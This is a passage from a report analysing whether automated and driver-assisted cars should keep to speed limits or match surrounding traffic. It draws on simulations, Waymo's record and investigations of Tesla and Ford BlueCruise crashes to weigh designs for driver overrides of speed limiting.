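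Crashes between vehicles going the same way made up less than a third of all American crashes in 1996 and 5 per cent of fatal ones. Even if matching speeds prevented all of these fatal crashes, a 1.3 per cent increase in average speed, which is less than 1 mph at 70 mph, would cancel the benefit if fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of average speed. The comparison is rough, because the 5 per cent covers all roads and the share is probably higher on motorways, where there is no oncoming traffic and nobody turns across the road.

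The economist Charles Lave argued in 1985 that speed limits should aim to reduce the spread of speeds, which meant acting against slow drivers as well as fast ones. But slowing the fastest cars reduces both the spread and the average speed.

### Cars that keep to the limit in mixed traffic

Computer simulations suggest that cars that keep to the limit also slow the cars behind them. *An exploratory study to determine if a critical mass exists* (Searson, Woolley and Crotty, 2011, published by the University of Adelaide in 2024) simulated 12 km of road on which a growing share of cars could not exceed the limit. On a single-lane urban road, once 30 to 40 per cent of cars were capped, all cars travelled at close to the capped cars' speeds. The effect was weaker with two lanes or an overtaking lane, because faster drivers could get past.

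A car that matches the traffic has no such effect, because its target speed is the existing average. This benefit of keeping to the limit goes to everyone on the road, so comparing one car's crash risk at two speeds leaves it out.

The speed differences are also partly temporary, because they disappear as more cars keep to the limit. In the motorway example, two slow cars and 18 fast ones per kilometre lead to 360 overtakings an hour on each kilometre of road. The number rises to 1,000 with ten of each, then falls to 360 with 18 slow cars and to zero when every car keeps to the limit. The peak is lower if the capped cars also slow those behind them, as in the simulation.

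According to Searson and colleagues, Liu and Tate simulated the Leeds road network in *Network effects of intelligent speed adaptation systems* (2004) and found that capped cars reduced the variation in speeds and added no congestion. The evidence is less consistent on bunching, which leaves drivers less time to brake. One earlier simulation found that other drivers bunched up behind capped cars within 200 metres, while another found less bunching on single-lane roads as the number of capped cars grew. Simulated drivers don't tailgate out of irritation or look at their phones, so these models can't show how many rear-end crashes a slower car would cause.

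Recordings of real automated cars offer a little evidence on whether they surprise human drivers. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) analysed encounters between human drivers and cars from Waymo and Lyft at junctions without traffic lights. The automated cars kept larger safety margins, but their caution sometimes created situations that human drivers did not expect, which could be unsafe. However, people drove more consistently around automated cars than around one another.

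Google's early prototypes drove below the speed limit. In 2015 a police officer stopped one for apparently holding up traffic in a 35 mph zone, according to WGBH's *Google's Traffic Stop a Crash Course in Self-Driving Concerns* (2015). Google had capped the car at 25 mph. Waymo (2016) argued that other drivers could go around its prototypes because the larger roads usually had two or three lanes in each direction. The incident is a fair reason to object to an unnecessarily slow car, but not to one that drives at 35 mph in a 35 mph zone.

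Waymo's later record is more relevant. By May 2026, Waymo said its cars had driven 170 million miles with 13 times fewer injury-causing collisions than human drivers where it operates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because the miles include ordinary streets and Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in much more than speed.

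California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) lists the reasons as cars entering roadworks and one car trying to pass a Highway Patrol car that was slowing traffic. Neither reason involved a Waymo holding up faster cars. In the second case, the car should have matched the traffic, because the traffic was moving below the limit.

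### Streets with people on foot

In towns, the traffic is often a poor guide to a safe speed. Waymo (2023) measured the speeds of cars in San Francisco and Phoenix over ten days and found that they exceeded the limit up to 47 per cent of the time. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit* (2025), an opinion piece, argues that drivers treat the limit plus 10 mph as the normal speed because they know they are unlikely to get a ticket within that margin. An automated car that matches the traffic would therefore exceed the limit by the margin that police tolerate.

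On streets with pedestrians, the speed-difference argument counts against matching the traffic. Pedestrians walk at about 5 km/h, so a car that speeds up to match other cars increases the difference between its speed and theirs.

Johanna.be's test car reached an average of 44 km/h on the 30 km/h streets where it sped. If a child steps out 15 metres ahead, a car doing 30 stops after about 14 metres, assuming one second to react and braking at 6 m/s². A car doing 44 travels 12 metres before it begins to brake and hits the child at about 39 km/h, even if it was keeping pace with the traffic.

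A pedestrian's chance of surviving a collision falls steeply in this speed range. The Federal Highway Administration cites figures from 1995 in which 5 per cent of pedestrians died when a car hit them at 20 mph (32 km/h), 45 per cent at 30 mph and 85 per cent at 40 mph. The exact shares may have changed since then. Elvik's 2009 estimates give lower exponents for urban roads, so a given percentage of extra speed adds proportionally fewer deaths in towns than on country roads. But 44 mph in a 30 mph zone is 47 per cent over the limit, and if all traffic drove at that speed, even an exponent of 2.6 would give 2.7 times as many fatal crashes as at the limit.

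### Country roads and motorways

On a country road with one lane each way, the main danger of a slower car is that someone overtakes it into oncoming traffic. A driver who wants to do 95 km/h behind a car doing 80 needs about 12 seconds to gain 50 metres on it. With an oncoming car also doing 95, that takes more than 600 metres of clear road. Keeping to the limit therefore adds a risk of head-on crashes, which the American figure for crashes between vehicles going the same way doesn't include. But the most common crash on rural roads is a single vehicle running off the road, and higher speed makes that more likely and more severe. A slower car that lets a queue pass where there is room would reduce the danger from overtaking without speeding.

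The claim is most plausible on motorways, where nobody is on foot and all the traffic goes the same way. Even there, a car keeping to a correctly read limit is usually only a little slower than the others, and the Indiana study found almost no extra risk within 15 mph of the average speed. Lorries already travel more slowly than most cars, so a car that stays in the slow lane with them is not unusual.

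The claim that it is safer to match the traffic holds up only for large differences in speed. On the American highway where Teslarati's tester found cars doing more than 80 mph in a 55 zone, a car at 55 would be well outside the range the Indiana study found safe, especially in a fast lane. Enforcing or raising the limit would deal with that difference for every car, whereas matching the traffic deals with it only by adding another car at 80 mph.

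A car that wrongly applies a low limit can create a speed difference just as large. For example, it might miss the end of some roadworks and stay at 60 km/h among traffic doing 100. Speeding up then makes the car safer without breaking the law, which is the strongest argument for contextual speed.

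## Whether a driver's override makes driving safer

If a car wrongly stays at 60 km/h in traffic moving at 100 km/h, the driver can press the accelerator to speed up. Drivers can also use the accelerator to exceed a limit that the car has identified correctly. Whether the override makes driving safer depends on how often drivers use it for each purpose and how much protection the car still provides during an override.

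### What the accelerator switches off

Adaptive cruise control slows a car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, and automatic emergency braking brakes hard when a collision is about to happen. Pressing the accelerator suspends cruise control's braking and can also cancel emergency braking.

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida in a lawsuit over a 2019 Tesla Model S, describes the car's driver override in unusual detail. Pressing the accelerator took the car above the cruise control's maximum speed while Autopilot, Tesla's older assistance system, kept steering. After six seconds, a dashboard message warned that cruise control would not brake. When the driver released the pedal, the car returned to its set speed.

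Emergency braking is harder to cancel. According to Tesla's *Model 3 Owner's Manual*, it is on whenever the driver starts the car, though the driver can disable it for that journey. The listed conditions that affect it include the driver increasing pressure on the accelerator from below 90 per cent to above 90 per cent while the car is already braking. A driver can therefore override the braking when the car reacts to something harmless, but can also override it by accident after pressing the accelerator instead of the brake.

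Ford's BlueCruise has a similar override. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), which examined the system in two 2022 Mustang Mach-Es, shows that the cars record whether a driver has overridden emergency braking by steering or accelerating. If a driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, BlueCruise switches to a mode that requires hands on the wheel.

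The accelerator is therefore a poor way to correct a wrong limit for long. If the next sign is five kilometres away, the driver stuck at 60 km/h has to hold the pedal down for three minutes to travel at 100. In a car like the 2019 Tesla, cruise control would not brake for traffic during that time. If the driver raised the set speed to 100 instead, cruise control would still brake for traffic. The pedal is better for a few seconds of extra speed, such as to finish a lane change.

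### The speeds that each control allows

The table compares what each control allows when the car registers a limit of 50 km/h and the true limit is 30, 50 or 80 km/h.

| Driver's control | Highest speed | True limit 30 | True limit 50 | True limit 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cap, no override | 50 | 20 too fast | Legal | 30 below the limit |
| 10 per cent offset | 55 | 25 too fast | 5 too fast | 25 below the limit |
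| 50 per cent offset | 75 | 45 too fast | 25 too fast | 5 below the limit |
| Set speed of 30 | 30 | Legal | 20 below the limit | 50 below the limit |
| Accelerator held at 80, then released | 80, then back to 50 | 50 too fast, then 20 | 30 too fast, then legal | Legal, then 30 below |

If the car wrongly takes the limit to be 50, a 50 per cent offset lets it travel at 75. This nearly corrects the error if the true limit is 80, but if the true limit is 30, the car may travel at two and a half times the limit, with 6.25 times the kinetic energy it would have at the limit. A strict cap at 50 is also too high for a true limit of 30, and allows 2.8 times the energy. The driver can respond to the actual error only by changing the set speed or using the accelerator, and only changing the set speed can correct a limit that is too high while the car keeps steering.

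### How many overrides are corrections

The share of overrides that are corrections depends on how often the car has the right limit and how often drivers choose to speed. Suppose the limit changes 1,000 times, and the car's limit is too low after 30 changes, too high after another 30 and right after the other 940. Drivers press the accelerator in 90 per cent of the cases where the car's limit is too low, and in 10 per cent of the other 970 cases because they want to speed. That makes 27 corrections and 97 cases of speeding, so only 22 per cent of the overrides are corrections.

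If drivers exceeded the other limits only 1 per cent of the time, there would still be 27 corrections but only about ten cases of speeding, so 74 per cent of overrides would be corrections. In this example, drivers' restraint matters more than anything the manufacturer does.

As cars get better at reading signs, a smaller share of overrides correct a misread limit. If the car's limit is too low only ten times in 1,000 and too high another ten times, and drivers behave as in the first example, they use the override nine times to correct the limit and 99 times to speed. The override is still useful in those nine cases, but misread signs justify a smaller share of its use. A rule that made sense for less accurate cars may therefore need tightening as cars improve.

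These figures are only illustrative, and they count overrides rather than harm. Driving 5 km/h over the limit on an empty motorway is much less dangerous than staying at 50 km/h among lorries doing 90, and driving at 75 in a 30 zone is more dangerous than either.

### The crash at Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in the Model S involved in the lawsuit. He was on a two-lane country road with Autopilot on, which restricted the car to 45 mph on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

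The speed limit was also 45 mph, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, so Autopilot's ceiling would have kept the car within the limit if McGee had not pressed the accelerator.

At 62 mph, the car had 1.9 times the kinetic energy it would have had at 45 mph. But speed alone does not explain why McGee failed to stop. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres). With a one-second reaction time and braking at 6 m/s², a car stops in 54 metres from 45 mph and 92 metres from 62 mph, so an attentive driver would have had plenty of room at either speed.

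The override did more harm because the car kept steering itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the warning that cruise control would not brake came 66 seconds before the crash, and the car continued to steer "as designed" while McGee pressed the pedal. The steering kept the car on the road well enough for him to look away, while his pressing the pedal overrode the system's speed and suspended its ordinary braking. In a car without automated steering, a driver who bent down for a phone might soon have felt the car drift, though he might also have crashed anyway. One of the plaintiffs' experts accepted that McGee could still have been distracted without Autopilot.

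The car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not sound an alarm or brake for them. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking. They agreed that McGee never pressed the pedal beyond 20 per cent. That is far below the threshold in the Model 3 manual, but McGee was driving a different model, and one of the plaintiffs' experts never firmly concluded that emergency braking should have acted.

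Tesla argued at trial that McGee was fully at fault because he was pressing the accelerator and overriding the cruise control, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says*. In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla was held liable for $243 million, made up of $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Electrek, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla was expected to appeal, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026).

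The verdict does not establish that letting drivers override the speed is a defect. The two design theories Marquette describes concerned where Autopilot would operate and how well it kept drivers attentive. Tesla told owners to use Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, only on highways and other limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it elsewhere. However, the jury did not accept the driver's foot on the accelerator as a complete defence for Tesla.

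### A full press in a residential street

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a 2025 Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed someone inside. The driver had engaged FSD, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator fully, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The car was doing more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. It went straight at a junction where the road ended and drivers had to turn right.

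Fortune (2026) reports that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on. That fits NTSB's account, because an override leaves the system engaged. It may also explain why early statements about such crashes seem to conflict, since the driver says the system was on while the manufacturer says who was controlling the speed.

Ashok Elluswamy put the speed at 73 mph and wrote that the driver "had the accelerator pressed even after the crash", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Next Web (2026) suggests that the driver mistook the accelerator for the brake. Pressing the pedal after the impact is consistent with that mistake, but the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

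If the driver did press the wrong pedal, the override was unintended. Engineers can guard against such mistakes without removing the override. An older Model S manual, Tesla's *Collision Avoidance Assist*, describes a function that reduces motor torque, and sometimes brakes, when the car detects an object in its path. In Tesla's example, a driver stopped in front of a closed garage door presses hard on the accelerator, and the car still hits the door but with less force. In its preliminary account, the NTSB doesn't say whether any such function acted in Katy.

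Capping the override would limit speed more directly. If the pedal could have added no more than 20 mph to a correctly detected limit of 30 mph, the car would have reached at most 50 mph, with about half the kinetic energy it had at 70 mph. Few emergencies require a driver to go 70 mph on a residential street.

### The BlueCruise crashes

At Key Largo and Katy, the driver's foot was on the accelerator. In Philadelphia, at 3.16 in the morning on 3 March 2024, Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system was steering a Mustang Mach-E and holding its speed at about 72 mph through roadworks on Interstate 95, where the limit was 45. The Ford hit a stationary Hyundai and pushed it into a stationary Toyota, killing the drivers of both stationary cars. The Ford's recorder showed no braking, steering or accelerator input in the last five seconds.

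The NTSB found several causes unrelated to the speed setting. It estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL (the legal limit is 0.08) and concluded that she had probably been using her phone. But it also listed the car's speed as a contributing factor, along with Ford's failure to properly integrate its speed limiting with BlueCruise.

Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control adjusts the set speed to the limit from signs and the map. BlueCruise works whether or not the driver has turned this feature on. It also lets drivers choose a speed up to 20 mph above the detected limit, so in the roadworks it would have allowed 65 mph, at which a car has about twice the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph. In a summary of its findings, the NTSB writes that this tolerance reduces the system's "protective benefits."

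The car was travelling at 72 mph, more than 20 mph above the 45 mph roadworks limit, so NTSB inferred that Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control was off. This inference depends on the camera having detected the roadworks signs. If the camera missed them, the car could have used the 55 mph limit still in its map, and a 20 mph tolerance would have allowed up to 75 mph with the function on and working as designed. NTSB relied on the camera because the signs were clearly visible and Ford's software gives signs priority over the map. This is plausible, but the car recorded neither the detected limit nor whether the function was on.

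The high speed also removed a safeguard. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving, because Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for bridges and signs. Below 65 mph, it can respond if the sensors detect the vehicle with enough confidence. A driver who sets 72 mph in a 45 mph zone therefore loses this function as well as stopping distance, and the owner's manual doesn't mention the threshold. NTSB concluded that at 45 mph, the collision warning and emergency braking would also have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe, and an attentive driver would have had nearly eight seconds of clear view.

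A strict speed cap would have made little difference in the other crash that NTSB investigated. In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver. The limit was 70 mph, so even at the limit the car would have been above Ford's 65 mph threshold. NTSB mainly blamed the Mach-E driver's distraction by the car's screen and his reliance on the automation.

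According to ArcaMax, Ford replied that alcohol was a key factor and that NTSB had "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Ford and NTSB can both be right, because NTSB objects to what Ford designed the system to permit. NTSB called the top speed of 113 mph in hands-on mode "clearly excessive", although neither driver had come near that speed.

These crashes can't show whether overrides do more good than harm, because courts and safety boards have no record of drivers who correct a false 30 limit on a motorway and arrive safely. The crashes do show how an override can go wrong. The driver at Katy may have confused the pedals, and the drivers in the other crashes had stopped watching the road.

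### Drivers who do not slow the car

A driver has good reason to notice when the car's speed limit is too low, because the car crawls and other drivers catch up. A limit that is too high is harder to notice, because the ride is smooth, the car's speed matches the limit on the screen, and the traffic may be going just as fast. Drivers are therefore most likely to correct the errors that inconvenience them, while correcting the errors that endanger pedestrians depends on whether they are paying attention.

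Traficom calls the driver's monitoring and intervention the primary means of managing risk in Tesla's European system. It also points out that hands-free driving adds a step to taking over. The driver has to move a hand to the wheel, which may be turning, while still watching the road. Braking doesn't require this step, but the driver must first notice that the car is going too fast.

Several studies that NTSB summarizes suggest that many drivers would not be paying enough attention to override the system when needed. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), at IIHS, surveyed owners of cars with partial automation from three manufacturers. The share who were comfortable treating the system as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 per cent by make, and owners who were more comfortable also reported doing more non-driving activities at the wheel. In a 2025 study of everyday driving by Mueller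 and others, drivers who were supposed to keep their hands on the wheel received an initial warning for taking them off every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 60 mph.

Better automation can make drivers less attentive. Reagan and others (2025) found that drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks with a newer system, which steered for longer without interruption, than with an earlier one from the same manufacturer. The studies measured attention to the road, not responses to a wrong speed limit, so they don't show how often a driver would miss one, though a driver who is looking down can't see a speed limit sign.

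Cameras that watch the driver help only partly. Ford's system gives its first alert after the driver has looked away for five seconds. At 50 km/h the car covers 69 metres in that time, enough to pass a 30 sign without the driver seeing it. In San Antonio, brief glances at the road kept resetting the timer. In Philadelphia, the system rated the driver as attentive for the last five seconds because she was facing forwards, although its camera image showed her holding what looked like a phone in front of her. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that its monitoring also "may fail to issue alerts when the driver is inattentive".

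McGee's history shows that warnings can achieve little when the driver can clear them. Autopilot had locked him out for inattention 23 times in three months. He often cleared the lockout by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive, then carried on using Autopilot. It had already locked him out once on the trip that ended in the crash.

A correct speed limit can make up for a good deal of inattention. With braking at 6 m/s², a driver who reacts in one second stops from 50 km/h in 30 metres. At 30 km/h, a driver could take almost three seconds to react and still stop in the same distance. A car that wrongly holds 50 in a 30 zone therefore gives its driver almost two seconds less to react within that distance, so it needs a more attentive driver than a car with the right limit does.

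Figures on how Tesla's hands-free design affects reaction times in Europe are not public. In April 2026 ETSC asked RDW for them, and asked how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers would come to rely too much on the system over weeks and months of use.

### Between free override and none

Designers can choose something between a pedal that overrides everything and one that overrides nothing. The next table shows how some of these intermediate designs might have affected the three crashes in which the car was far above the limit. The entries are inferences from the recorded facts and assume that everything else stayed the same.

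| Design | Key Largo: 62 mph in a 45 zone | Philadelphia: 72 in a 45 zone | Katy: over 70 in a 30 zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed above the believed limit | 45 mph | 45 mph, or 55 if the car used its map | 30 mph |
| Pedal that resists above the limit | Might have discouraged a light press | No effect, since she was not pressing the pedal | Little effect on a full press |
| Pedal adds at most 10 mph to the limit | 55 mph | No effect | 40 mph |
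| Override ends after ten seconds | 45 mph, unless he pressed again | No effect | Depends on how long the driver had pressed |
| Speed settings reset at each start | No effect | No effect if she set the speed on that trip | No effect |

The Philadelphia column is nearly empty because most of these designs apply to the accelerator pedal, and the Ford was following a set speed. Regulating only the accelerator would therefore not address this case. The NTSB recommended that Ford adjust the tolerance of its speed assistance to the system's capabilities, the traffic and the complexity of the road, and that the US transport department write guidelines on maximum speeds for such systems. A tolerance that dropped to zero in roadworks would have held the Ford to 45 mph, provided that the camera read the signs and the function was on.

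Pedal resistance, one of the options under the European ISA rules, makes speeding take more effort but doesn't prevent it. It suits a driver who has drifted above the limit without noticing. But if the system applies too low a limit, a driver going at the real limit has to push against the pedal until the next sign. A driver who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake may respond to the resistance by pushing harder.

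A time limit on the override works well for a lane change but badly when the car has detected the wrong speed limit. The driver stuck at 60 for five kilometres would have to renew a ten-second override 17 times. A correction would work better if it lasted until the car detected the next change of speed limit, since the error usually ends there. The driver could reject the detected limit with a button and use the pedal only for short bursts. Drivers could abuse the button too, but the car could record its use, which would show whether they mostly reject false limits or true ones.

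Resetting a driver's settings at each start is already common. Ford and Tesla both turn emergency braking back on when the driver starts the car, and Tesla's European speed offset now returns to zero. Resetting stops an old choice from persisting unnoticed, but it also let McGee escape his lockouts. A restriction for inattention should therefore remain after the car is parked, even though permission to speed should expire. One of the plaintiffs' experts argued that a longer wait after each lockout would have prevented the Key Largo crash, according to Marquette University Law School. Tesla called the idea too speculative, but the court let the jury hear it.

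Another compromise is to let drivers go faster but with less convenience, as Ford does by switching out of hands-free mode at 80 mph. Because that threshold is fixed, the switch did not happen at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. If Ford tied it to the speed limit instead, drivers who chose to exceed the limit would have to hold the wheel. That might have made it harder for the Philadelphia driver to hold her phone in front of her, and a similar rule at Key Largo could have required McGee to hold the wheel for as long as he pressed the accelerator. The rule would also slightly burden drivers whose cars had the limit wrong, but they could still reach the legal speed.

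Drivers should be able to slow the car without switching off the automation. In a current Tesla, pressing the brake switches FSD off. A short touch could instead lower the maximum speed and leave the steering on, while a firm press would still end the automation. Some evidence supports sharing control this way, but it concerns steering. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), cited by NTSB, found that drivers stayed more engaged with systems that let them steer alongside the automation, though lane-keeping was less precise. Finding out whether shared control of speed has the same effect would require a separate test with drivers who have used the system long enough to stop watching it closely.
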